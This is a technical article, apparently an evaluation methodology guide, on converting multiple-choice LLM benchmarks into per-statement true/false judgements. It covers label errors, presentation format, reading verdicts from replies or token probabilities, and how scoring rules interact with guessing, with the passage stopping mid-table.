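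People also disagree about which distractors are defensible. When Harris and colleagues' reviewers checked the same 150 questions, they agreed on 81%, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) added borrowed distractors to existing questions and had two reviewers check the same 200. One reviewer found both the key and a borrowed distractor defensible in 43 questions, and the other in 15. Neither reviewer was a specialist in the subjects, and flagged questions made up about half of the sample, so neither count gives a rate for the whole benchmark. But the two counts differ almost threefold, which suggests that many of these statements have no settled label.

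The effect on a comparison between models depends on how many questions are faulty. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, made 14 revisions in a sample of 400 questions. Claude's score rose by 1.5 points and Qwen's by 1 point, and Claude stayed ahead. In contrast, Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 of the 100 MMLU virology questions they checked. The largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th on all 100 questions but tied for first on those without errors.

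### How small error rates add up

As with faulty rewrites, the chance of at least one wrong label grows with the size of the set. If each label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, a set of *n* statements contains at least one wrong label with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Wrong labels | Sets of 4 with an error | Sets of 10 with an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
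| 2% | 8% | 18% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% |

If 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge of ten-statement sets would score 82% under exact match, but 98% if the grader scored each verdict separately.

Real errors tend to cluster, so they affect fewer sets than independent errors would. A wrong letter in the answer key produces two wrong labels in the same set, because it marks the correct option false and an incorrect one true. If every faulty set of ten had exactly two wrong labels, a 2% error rate would affect 10% of the sets rather than 18%. A lost comparison, as in the argon example, puts even more errors in a single set.

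### Rewording can change the verdict

A model may judge a statement differently when its wording changes, even if the statement has a clear truth value. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of true and false statements from four datasets, including MMLU. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. Then they measured how well ten open-weight models could still separate the true statements from the false ones.

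One of the three methods comes close to per-option verification. It asks the model whether a statement is true or false and compares the probabilities of the two answers. The other two train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. The result for each method is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

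On simple factual statements in their original wording, Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 with every method. Scores fell as the text became more unusual for the model, and they fell fastest with the direct true/false question. They fell about as steeply on the MMLU questions the model had answered correctly in the ordinary test as on MMLU as a whole. Translation lowered scores more than expected from how unusual it made the text. Negation, however, made no difference with one of the internal classifiers, which is mildly reassuring for the EXCEPT questions.

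Haller and colleagues acknowledge that many of their changes are artificial, and a benchmark conversion wouldn't produce some of them, such as Yoda's English. AUC also measures how the model ranks statements, so a fall in AUC doesn't show how many verdicts would change. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the larger Llama models held up slightly better with the direct question, so current frontier models may well be steadier. Still, conversion often produces slightly stiff sentences, such as those beginning "The type of water formation formed by clouds is". To check whether the stiffness matters for a particular model, evaluators can try two or three wordings on a sample and count the changed verdicts.

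### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to keep the comparison in the statement. "Of the four gases listed, nitrogen makes up the largest share of the atmosphere" is definitely true, however close the runner-up is. NCCPA's *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020), from the body that certifies physician assistants in the US, gives similar advice for ordinary multiple choice: use a superlative such as "most" or "best", and add "of the following". In a true/false set, though, these phrases reveal that only one statement can be true, and they make sense only when the full list is shown. The model can then pick the best option, mark it true and mark the rest false, which makes the task multiple choice again. The phrase also doesn't help with Ash, because people disagree about the comparison itself.

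A more thorough repair is to have experts relabel every statement without seeing the original key. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options, or about 114,000 statements. At one minute each, one reader would need about 1,900 hours, and the disagreements above suggest that one reader isn't enough. The readers also have to know the subject. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical benchmarks in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). *HLE-Verified* (2026), a review of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, kept only 668 of its 2,500 questions unchanged. The rest needed repair or went into an uncertain pool.

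Language models can reduce the number of questions that people need to check. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replace all the distractors with city names and send a person the questions that models still get wrong. This works well for finding wrong keys, but less well for finding distractors that are also true, because it removes the original distractors. The auditing prompt in *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark project, is better suited to that. A model solves the question independently and labels every option correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the question fails if more than one option is correct or any is ambiguous. For true/false use, several correct options would be fine as long as the key is updated, and only the ambiguous options would need to be removed.

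Dropping disputed statements is simple but can remove many questions. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), 92 of 300 questions failed a strict audit, which required a stable answer, unambiguous wording and distractors that are really false, along with some conditions specific to that study. In MMLU, such losses would be greatest in subjects like law and formal logic. Removing individual statements, as Wang and colleagues did with faulty distractors, preserves more of the test, and is partly why 17% of MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options. Removing disputed statements can also make the test too easy. MITE warns that true/false questions are generally either too ambiguous or, once the ambiguity is removed, so easy that they don't separate those who know the subject from those who don't.

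Another option is to allow "cannot be determined" as a verdict. This gives a model an honest response to "Argon is common in Earth's atmosphere", but the key then has to record which statements are undecidable, and the experts may disagree about that too. Models may also hardly use it. *SWORD* (2026) had models judge 2,500 statements in each of eight languages, and the Llama and Mistral models almost never answered "Unsure". However, "Unsure" may only mean that the model doesn't know, so a grader would have to distinguish it from "cannot be determined". A third label is probably more useful to the people who prepare the key, as in *KLEAR*, than to the model taking the test.

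Evaluators who don't need to reuse an old benchmark can start with statements instead of converting multiple-choice questions. *Encyclo-K* (2025) assembles its questions from statements already labelled correct or incorrect, so nobody has to infer from a "best answer" key that the other options are false. The labels still have to be right, and evaluators can't directly compare scores on the new questions with past results on the old ones.

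## Should the statements be judged together or one at a time, and how is each verdict read?

The four statements about the atmosphere can go to a model in one prompt or in four. In joint presentation, as in Liu and colleagues' ReVeL, one prompt contains all of a question's statements, and the model returns a list of verdicts. In separate presentation, each statement gets its own prompt, and the model has no access to the other statements or its earlier verdicts.

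Showing the statements together preserves most of what makes multiple choice easy. A model can still work by elimination or spot a statement whose length or wording differs from the rest. It can also assume that exactly one statement is true, even if the prompt never says so, and mark the most plausible one true and the others false. When each statement is shown separately, the model has to judge whether oxygen makes up most of the atmosphere without seeing any alternatives. It may well still consider nitrogen, but it has to come up with that option itself.

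Judging the statements one at a time takes *k* calls for a question with *k* options, and each call has to repeat any passage or image the question needs. For MMLU-Pro, that is about 114,000 calls.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), a comparison of models that grade answers, uses a design in between. It shows the judge a question with its four options, tells it that exactly one is correct, and asks whether a proposed option is that one. Judging all four options this way would take four calls, but in each call the judge could still compare the options and rely on one of them being correct.

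### How much the other options help

The closest evidence comes from related tasks. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) looked at ARC Challenge, the harder part of the school science benchmark ARC. Evaluators used to score each option without showing the model the others. When the options appeared together, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 64% to 93%. Part of the gain came from questions that hardly make sense without the other options. The 29-point rise shows how much a model can gain from comparing options, but it doesn't measure the gap between joint and separate true/false verdicts, because the model picked an answer in both set-ups instead of judging each option true or false.

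In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) came closer to true/false verdicts. They had a model answer a question five times, then showed it all five answers as "brainstormed ideas" and asked whether a particular one was true. On short-answer questions, the model judged significantly better than when it saw only that one answer. The benefit was smaller for long answers such as computer programs. The model wasn't told that any of the ideas was right, so seeing alternatives seems to help even without the assumption that one must be true.

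Judging several things at once can also make verdicts less accurate. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six models decide whether a long piece of work met written criteria, giving them either one criterion or several per call, and compared the yes-or-no verdicts with human labels. For research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, the number of criteria made little difference. For transcripts of coding sessions, which averaged 49,400 tokens, every model did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding evidence scattered through a long text. Short exam statements are probably more like the research reports, but statements about a long legal file may be more like the coding transcripts.

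### Verdicts that contradict one another

When a model judges each statement separately, it can accept both nitrogen and oxygen, or reject all four gases. Suppose it judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Given four statements of which one is true, it will mark exactly one true in 68% of sets, none in 7%, and two or more in 25%. Marking exactly one true doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since in about 2% of all sets that one is a wrong option.

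Counting the "true" verdicts in each set is the simplest check, and it needs no answer key. It works only if the statements exclude one another, as when each names a different gas as making up most of the atmosphere. It doesn't work if each statement says that a different gas is a noble gas, because several of them can be true.

*Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) checks consistency by asking a model which options are correct and then, in a second prompt, which are incorrect. However many options are correct, every option missing from the second list should appear in the first. If a model lists only nitrogen as correct but only argon and carbon dioxide as incorrect, its second answer implies that oxygen is correct too. The equivalent for single statements is to ask about a statement and its negation, which should get opposite verdicts.

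*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found contradictions of this kind even in simple relations, such as which of two events came first. Sometimes a model assumed different dates for the same event in different answers. Other errors came from a bias toward one answer, such as "before", or from reasoning about A and B in the wrong order and not reversing the conclusion. Of these causes, inconsistent assumptions matter most for separate verdicts, because each call may assume different facts.

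An evaluator who scores by exact match doesn't need to resolve contradictions. If only one statement in a set is true and the model marks two as "true", its verdicts can't match the key, so the set counts as wrong. If an application needs a single coherent answer, the model can review and revise its conflicting verdicts, although it is then judging the statements together. Alternatively, the application can keep the "true" verdict with the highest probability and change the others to "false".

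Requiring exactly one statement to be true makes separate true-or-false verdicts mathematically equivalent to multiple choice. Suppose a model gives statement *i* a score *sᵢ*, with higher scores meaning more confidence that it is true. The usual way to turn this score into a probability is the sigmoid function, *pᵢ* = 1/(1 + e^(−*sᵢ*)). If the verdicts are treated as independent and exactly one must be true, the probability that it is statement *i* is proportional to *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*), which equals e^(*sᵢ*). Dividing by the sum of these values over all statements gives the softmax, the standard formula for choosing among options. *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests* (2023) describes a softmax system as determining which option is correct and a sigmoid system as determining whether a given option is correct.

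In this invented example, the second model's scores are all four points lower than the first's. The two models give opposite verdicts when each statement is judged separately, but their results are identical when exactly one statement has to be true.

| Statement: most of the atmosphere is… | Lenient model, separate probabilities | Strict model, separate probabilities | Either model, exactly one true |
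| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Nitrogen | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Argon | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.02 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The lenient model accepts oxygen and nitrogen, and the strict one rejects every option. Both fail the true/false test, but both get full marks if they must mark exactly one option true. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it discards their absolute level, which separate verdicts are meant to measure.

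Researchers have applied similar reasoning to training. *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?* (2020) proposed training models to make a separate right-or-wrong decision for each option, on the grounds that a model trained to pick one needs only a minimal gap between the right option and the rest. *Two is Better than Many?* (2022) found that training models to judge each option separately generally gave better results than the traditional scoring method across ten benchmarks, though not on every one.

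### The Japanese bar examination

The multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar examination already consists largely of true/false statements. A typical question gives three to five statements about a legal topic, and the candidate either marks each one true or false or chooses the option that lists the right combination. Examiners wrote the statements to be true or false, so converting them avoids the problem of options that are the "best" answer without being strictly true. Two research groups have used the examination, one splitting the questions into single statements and the other keeping them whole.

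Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) split the questions from 2015 to 2024 into 3,464 single statements for their dataset *JBE-QA*. They left out 52 questions that didn't fit the format, 46 of them from criminal law. Each statement comes with the context needed to judge it alone, such as the topic, the facts of a case, or an instruction to follow the Supreme Court's precedents. The labels are nearly balanced, with 47.6% true.

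Cao and colleagues tested 26 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, and told each to reply with only 1 for true or 0 for false. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's "true" verdicts that are right with the share of true statements it identifies. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.861 with four worked examples in the prompt. GPT-5 reached 0.794 without examples. The paper puts random guessing at 0.488, but answering "true" every time would score about 0.645. Several open-weight models scored between 0.60 and 0.65, which may therefore overstate their legal knowledge.

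Shin (2026) objected, in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, that a score on split statements doesn't show whether a model could pass the exam. Shin kept 460 questions from 2019 to 2024 in their original form, so a model has to judge a question's statements in a single answer, such as "212" for three statements. Shin used the 2024 questions for testing and the earlier ones for training. All the models were versions of GPT-4.1. One was fine-tuned (trained further) on the whole questions, and another on 2,770 split statements from JBE-QA.

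Shin also added a self-check, in which the same model receives the question again with its own answer and is told to change the answer only if it is clearly wrong. The table gives the average of three runs under the official points rule, which allows some partial credit. To pass in 2024, a candidate needed 93 of 175 points and at least 40% in each area of law.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Points | Points with self-check |
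| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning, five examples in the prompt | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuned on split statements | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Fine-tuned on whole questions | 92.3 | 94.7 |

Only the version fine-tuned on whole questions and given the self-check passed on average, scoring 94 to 96. The version fine-tuned on split statements did slightly worse than the model with no fine-tuning, even though it trained on far more items.

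Shin concludes that splitting the questions teaches fragments of law that the model can't combine. Part of the problem seems to be the answer format. In one example, the model trained on split statements returned four digits for a question with three statements. It had learned to give one verdict at a time, but the test required a verdict for each statement in a single answer. The self-check raised its score by 16.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the model that had practised the right format. A gap of 14 points remained, so format may not be the whole explanation.

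The experiment compares ways of *training*, and every test used whole questions, so it doesn't show that separate verdicts are a poor *measure* of legal knowledge. The two studies' results for GPT-4.1 may even be consistent. Its F1 on the split statements was about 0.73. If it also judged about 73% of statements correctly, with independent errors, it would get all three verdicts right on 39% of three-statement questions. Without fine-tuning, it answered 39% to 40% of Shin's whole questions correctly. The match is rough, since F1 isn't accuracy and many questions have five statements or a list of combinations, but it suggests that the low score on whole questions could come largely from errors on individual statements adding up.

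Splitting the questions produced thousands of separate verdicts, which showed that models knew the Constitution better than the Civil Code or the Penal Code. However, 52 questions couldn't be split and had to be dropped, and the results could no longer be compared directly with the pass mark. Splitting also removed the need to fill in an answer sheet correctly, which the examination requires but which doesn't test knowledge of the law.

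### Reading the verdict from the text

The most direct way to get a verdict is to have the model write one and a program extract it, but this can fail badly. In *JBE-QA*, Cao and colleagues counted every reply other than a bare 1 or 0 as "false". Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave its verdict and then explained it, so only 2.7% of its replies were in the required form, and its F1 was 0.055. With four examples in the prompt, too few to teach it Japanese law, every reply was in the required form and its F1 rose to 0.751.

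Examples had the opposite effect on LLM-jp-3.1-13B, a Japanese open-weight model. It answered, then continued with text about cash and extortion, the subject of the last example. The share of usable replies dropped from 100% to 20%, and F1 dropped from 0.582 to 0.244. In both cases, counting unreadable replies separately revealed the cause. A program that looked for the verdict at the start of each reply would have been able to read many of them.

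Looser reading can mistake an answer to the question for a verdict. OpenCompass, a collection of evaluation software, includes graders in which a model judges a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question, replying A for correct or B for incorrect. The program takes the first capital A or B in the reply. But the quoted question also has options A and B, so a judge that answers the question instead can appear to have given a verdict. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small Llama model in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, reordering the options of 500 cases. The judge gave 44 wrong verdicts when the right answer had the same letter as the wrong verdict, and one when the right answer was C or D. In the software's usual order, every reply looked like a valid verdict, so counting unreadable replies would not have revealed the problem.

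### Reading the verdict from probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator can compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" where the verdict should appear, instead of waiting for the model to write it. This gives a degree of confidence as well as a verdict.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method as P(True). They wanted to know whether a model can tell that an option is correct "when judged independently", and first tried replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. So they instead showed the model a question with a single proposed answer, followed by "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probabilities of the two labels.

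The method was tested on the correct option and one random wrong option from each question in a large benchmark collection. The largest model was well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers it rated 70% likely to be true were true. It was overconfident only near 0% and 100%. A version trained to be a helpful assistant was poorly calibrated on other tests until its probabilities were rescaled. Rescaling changes the model's confidence in a verdict but can't change which of two labels is more probable, so it matters little if only the verdicts count.

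Later results are more mixed. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open-weight models choose an answer and then judge it. Phalod added up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "True" and "TRUE", before comparing them with those of "False". AUC here measures how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On ARC Challenge, P(True) gave a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for a confidence score based on the likelihood of the chosen option. On TruthfulQA, the AUC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and for TinyLlama it fell from 0.562 to 0.363, well below chance. For another model, rewording the true/false prompt changed P(True) from slightly better than the likelihood score to clearly worse.

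A more basic failure occurs when the model isn't about to give a verdict. Guo and colleagues found this in lm-polygraph, an open-source library for estimating how certain a model is. For MMLU, the library's prompt quotes the question and its original instruction to reply with the letter of an option. It then presents the model's own answer and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The library reads the probability of the word "True" at the start of the reply.

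Three Qwen3 models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability that was typically less than one in a billion. Over 500 questions each, their most probable next token was instead one of the letters A to D in 387, 496 and 500 cases. A and B could have been verdicts, since they are also the labels for true and false, but more than a third of the letters were C or D, which only make sense as answers to the quoted question. The library still returned a number every time, and its average AUC on MMLU was 0.503, no better than chance.

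Guo and colleagues tried several fixes. In one, they began the model's reply with "The possible answer is (" and compared the probabilities of A and B as the next token. They call these opening words an "answer stem", which is unrelated to the stem of a multiple-choice question. The figures below are averages over the three Qwen3 models. TriviaQA is a set of general knowledge questions without answer options.

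| What is read | AUC on MMLU | AUC on TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "True" alone, as in the library | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" alone, after deleting the quoted question's answer instruction | 0.587 | 0.731 |
| A against B, after the prefilled words | 0.632 | 0.868 |
| "True" against "False", in the original place | 0.660 | 0.860 |

The last row looks surprising because the model was very unlikely to write either word. The explanation is that the probability of "True" equals the combined probability of "True" and "False" multiplied by the share that goes to "True". In the smallest Qwen3 model, the share alone had an AUC of 0.674, but the combined probability tended to be lower for right answers than for wrong ones, so the product scored only 0.423. Dividing by the combined probability removes this misleading factor.

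Neither repair helps in every case. On MMLU, the library's method already scored 0.659 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and prefilling the words did not improve on that. In another experiment, where models predicted whether a reader would answer a question correctly, comparing the permitted replies at the original position remained at chance, while prefilling the words raised the AUC from 0.493 to 0.615. These models are fairly small, and all the tests measured confidence in a model's own answers instead of verdicts on every option. But the underlying mistake can occur in any prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question with its instructions, as a careless true/false conversion would.

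Reading the first token also works poorly for models that reason before answering, because that token is the start of their reasoning. The method requires token probabilities too, which some commercial models don't provide. For these models, reading the written verdict is the practical choice.

### Ranking the statements by likelihood

The third method measures how predictable each statement is and treats the most predictable one as the model's answer, without asking the model a question. The usual measure is perplexity, exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ*)), where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to token *i* given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

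Bondielli and colleagues used their free-standing sentences to compare this ranking with ordinary prompting on 95 open-weight models, from about 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters. They left out reasoning models.

Small models often did better with the ranking than with prompting. As models grew, prompted accuracy rose steeply, while the ranking's accuracy improved slowly and levelled off well below the best prompted results. Training models to follow instructions barely affected the ranking but let prompting overtake it at a smaller model size. The two most predictable statements usually had almost the same perplexity, so small differences in wording could decide which ranked first.

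In one control experiment on 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues also used likelihoods to choose among the options with the full question in view. These results improved with model size much as prompting did, so the slow growth doesn't come from using likelihood itself. It appears when the model is given neither the question nor the other options. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models improve more at using stored knowledge to select an answer than at ranking true sentences above false ones. The likelihood ranking also reflects how common a phrase is, which has little to do with whether the model treats it as true.

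A more basic drawback of likelihood ranking for per-option verification is that it always produces exactly one winner, even if every statement is false or three are true. It is another form of multiple choice and doesn't judge whether each statement is true.

### A short protocol

1. Use separate presentation if the aim is to find out whether a model can judge a claim without comparing options. Start a new conversation for each statement, include any passage or case it depends on, and leave out the other options and the original instruction to choose a letter.
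2. If cost rules this out, use joint presentation and label the results accordingly. Number the statements and ask for a numbered verdict on each, so that a missing one is obvious. Don't reveal how many are true, and mix in sets with none or several.
3. Run a sample both ways with the same sentences. The difference estimates how much the model gains or loses from seeing the statements together.
4. Let the model reason if it can, and ask for the verdict on a final line in a fixed form. Record each reply as true, false or unreadable, and report the unreadable share for every model. Never count an unreadable reply as "false" without saying so.
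5. Before relying on token probabilities, look at what the model would actually write at that point. Check that the verdict labels start with different tokens and together hold at least half the probability. If they don't, try prefilled words, repeat these checks, and test the resulting verdicts against known answers.
6. Publish the number of one-true sets with no "true" verdict, with one, and with several. Leave contradictions as they are when scoring.
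7. If a model's verdicts vary from run to run, take a majority of three to five. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within that range, and no number of repeats will correct an error that the model makes every time.

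## How should a set of verdicts be scored, and how far can guessing get?

A model that marks the nitrogen and oxygen statements true and the other two false has judged three of the four statements correctly, but it hasn't answered the question. Depending on the scoring rule, that response earns nothing, half a point or most of a point.

Schmidt, Raupach and colleagues (2021), in *Relation between examinees' true knowledge and examination scores*, reviewed the scoring of multiple true-false items in exams for people and found no consensus on the best method there either. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, count 27 scoring methods in the literature.

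### Five answers under five rules

Five rules are enough to show how far the scores can differ:

- Exact match gives 1 point if every verdict in the set is right and 0 otherwise.
- Per-statement accuracy is the number of right verdicts divided by the number of statements.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of true statements that the model marks true, and the share of false statements that it marks false.
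- Set overlap, also called the Jaccard index, compares the statements that are true with the statements that the model marks true. It divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one of them.
- A threshold rule gives partial credit if the number of errors stays within a limit. The half-point rule of some medical examinations gives 1 point for no errors, 0.5 for one error and 0 for more.

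The table applies them to five possible answers to the atmosphere question, where only the nitrogen statement is true.

| Answer | Marked true | Exact match | Per-statement accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Jaccard | Half-point rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | Nitrogen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All False | None | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All True | All four | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
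| One extra True | Nitrogen, oxygen | 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Wrong one True | Oxygen | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Per-statement accuracy and the half-point rule give "All False" and "One extra True" the same score, although only the second correctly marks nitrogen true. Balanced accuracy separates them because the one true statement counts as much as the three false ones together. Jaccard also separates them, because it gives no credit for marking a false statement false. Oddly, though, it scores marking everything true higher than marking only oxygen true.

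Both rules can require dividing by zero when a set has no true statement. In balanced accuracy, the share of true statements marked correctly is undefined for such a set, so evaluators should calculate the two shares over the whole test instead of set by set. Under Jaccard, a model that correctly marks nothing true scores 0 divided by 0, and the natural convention is to count that as 1.

To measure how much the choice of scoring rule matters, Kanzow and colleagues applied 40 rules to the same 828 responses by dental students in Göttingen to items with five or six statements. The average score was 0.51 under exact match, 0.68 under the half-point rule and 0.86 under per-statement accuracy. The pass mark in those examinations was 0.60, so the average response falls below it under exact match and above it under the other two rules. The averages imply that about 51% of the responses were perfect,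 33% had one error and 16% had more.

### What a test-taker who knows nothing can score

A test-taker who knows nothing about the atmosphere and flips a coin for each of *k* statements has a 1/2ᵏ chance of getting them all right, as exact match requires. That is 1 in 16 for four statements and 1 in 1,024 for ten. A blind guess in ordinary multiple choice succeeds 1 time in 4 or 1 time in 10 with the same numbers of options, so the true/false version looks much harder to guess.

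But a test-taker who sees all the statements and notices that the four gases are competing answers can do better than flipping a coin for each one. A one-true set of *k* statements has only *k* possible patterns of verdicts, so the test-taker can pick one statement at random, mark it true and mark the others false. This guess gets the whole set right with probability 1/*k*, the same as in multiple choice.

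Separate presentation makes that harder. The guesser may still know that one statement in *k* is true, but can't coordinate the verdicts. Suppose the guesser says "true" with probability *p* each time. The set comes out right if the one true statement gets a "true" (probability *p*) and each of the other *k* − 1 gets a "false" (probability 1 − *p* each). The chance of both is

*p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that *p* = 1/*k* is best. The guesser's chance of success is then 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.105 with four statements and 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039 with ten. For long sets it approaches 1/(*ek*), or about 37% of the chance for a whole-set guess.

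The other remedy is to vary how many statements are true. If anywhere from 1 to *k* − 1 of the *k* statements can be true, there are 2ᵏ − 2 possible patterns. If all patterns are equally likely, a guess at the whole set is right with probability 1/(2ᵏ − 2).

| Guesser | Four statements | Ten statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks one option in ordinary multiple choice | 25% | 10% |
| Sees the whole set and knows that exactly one is true | 25% | 10% |
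| Sees one statement at a time and says "true" with probability 1/*k* | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| Sees the whole set, with 1 to *k* − 1 true and all patterns equally likely | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| Flips a coin for each statement | 6.3% | 0.1% |

The true/false format therefore does not by itself reduce whole-set guessing. Presenting the statements separately reduces it, as does varying how many are true. ReVeL presents the statements together, so a model that recognises that exactly one is true has the same chance of guessing the whole set correctly as it had of guessing the original multiple-choice answer.

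In joint presentation, the best blind guess is the most common pattern of verdicts in the test, and its success rate is that pattern's share of the sets. If an evaluator varies the number of true statements so that sets of four have zero, one, two, three and four equally often, a fifth of the sets have no true statement, and a model can score 20% by marking everything false. With ten statements, the same design gives 1/11, or 9.1%, barely below the score from guessing on multiple choice. To make all 16 patterns of four verdicts equally common, six sets in every 16 need two true statements, four need one, four need three, one needs none and one needs four.

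Including a few sets with a different number of true statements does little to prevent successful guessing. If 90% of the four-statement sets still have exactly one true statement, marking one statement true at random and the rest false gets the whole set right at least 22.5% of the time.

Turning some statements into negations doesn't help either. A converter could write "Argon does not make up most of Earth's atmosphere" and do the same for oxygen, raising the number of true statements to three. But a guesser who sees the set can still pick one of the four gases, work out all four verdicts from that choice, and be right one time in four. To prevent this, the number of correct *answers* to the question has to vary, as it can with "Which of these is a noble gas?"

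Xu and colleagues show how much this kind of information helps real models on SATA-BENCH, where every question has at least two correct options. The three models they studied more closely gave the complete list of correct options 33% of the time on average. This rose to 54% when the prompt stated the exact number of correct options, but fell to 27% when it stated the average number instead. Some of the gain must come from correcting the models' tendency to pick too few options, so it isn't all due to better guessing. Still, any model that recognises a one-true set has the same information.

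### How partial credit rewards marking everything false

A model that guesses needs luck to score under exact match, but not under partial credit. If exactly one of *k* statements is true, marking them all false guarantees a per-statement accuracy of (*k* − 1)/*k*, which rises from 75% with four statements to 90% with ten. Any lean towards "false" will raise a model's score, even if it isn't a deliberate strategy.

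Under the half-point rule, answering "All False" to a set with one true statement always makes exactly one error, so it always earns half a point. Marking one of four statements true at random earns only 0.25 on average, because the guess is right a quarter of the time and otherwise makes two errors and earns nothing.

Examiners adopted the half-point rule for a different kind of set. Krebs (1997), in *The Swiss Way to Score Multiple True*, reports that Swiss medical examinations have used items with four true/false decisions since the early 1970s. At first, a candidate needed all four right to get the point. In 1988 the examiners added a version that gives half a point for three right. These items are now called Kprim, and ETH Zürich's *Kprime(ETH)* (2025), an add-on for the teaching software Moodle, still offers the half-point rule as one of three scoring methods.

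Kanzow and colleagues explain that in multiple true-false items of this kind, any number of statements may be true, including none or all, and candidates don't know the number. "All False" therefore has no special advantage. If every pattern with one to three true statements is equally common, it earns 0.14 points on average, while the best blind answer, marking any two statements true, earns 0.21. "All False" gains its advantage when an evaluator applies the same rule to sets converted from multiple-choice questions, where exactly one statement is true.

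The half-point rule has two versions, which differ for longer sets. *The Relation Between Students’ Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics* describes a dental course that gave half a point only if a single verdict was wrong. The Swiss examinations in *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* gave it if more than half the verdicts were right. With four statements, both versions require three correct verdicts, but with six, the first allows one error and the second allows two. On the Göttingen responses, the looser version raises the average from 0.68 to 0.74, so reports of half-point scoring should specify the version.

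The Japanese bar examination uses a harsher threshold. As Shin describes it, when three or more verdicts form a group worth *n* points, one error leaves *n* − 2 points and two or more errors leave none. The first question in *短答式試験問題集［憲法］*, a constitutional law paper from the Ministry of Justice, has three statements about who holds constitutional rights and is worth three points, so one error loses two thirds of the credit. In a group of five statements worth four points, one error loses half.

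One of Shin's examples asks for verdicts on five statements about forgery and counterfeit money. The correct answer is 22121, where 1 means the statement is correct and 2 means it is incorrect. The model fine-tuned on whole questions initially answered 21121, with one error, and received two of the four points. The model without fine-tuning answered 21122 after its self-check, with three of the five verdicts right, and received no points.

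The strict scoring limits how many points guessing can earn. Coin flips earn on average 25% of the points on a three-statement group and 11% on a five-statement group, compared with 50% if each verdict counted separately. The strict scoring also keeps the percentage of points earned close to the percentage of questions answered entirely correctly. Shin's best version of GPT-4.1 answered 49% of the questions entirely correctly and earned 54% of the points, while the model without examples or fine-tuning answered 40% entirely correctly and earned 38% of the points.

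The simplest rule that deducts points for errors adds 1/*k* for each right verdict and subtracts 1/*k* for each wrong one. Coin flips then average zero, but "All False" still earns 0.5 when one option in four is true and 0.8 when one in ten is, because it makes only one error and every error loses the same amount.

Penalties are also unpopular with examiners for reasons unrelated to guessing. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, found none that deducted points. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* notes that courts in some countries, including Germany, may not accept such deductions, a difficulty that doesn't arise when testing language models.

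### What exact match hides

Exact match gives no credit for answering "All False" on one-true sets, but it penalizes one wrong verdict as heavily as getting every verdict wrong. The chance of at least one wrong verdict also grows with the size of the set, as it does for wrong labels in the key. If errors are independent, a model that judges each statement correctly with probability *a* gets a whole set of *k* statements right with probability *a*ᵏ.

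| Accuracy on each statement | Exact match, four statements | Exact match, ten statements |
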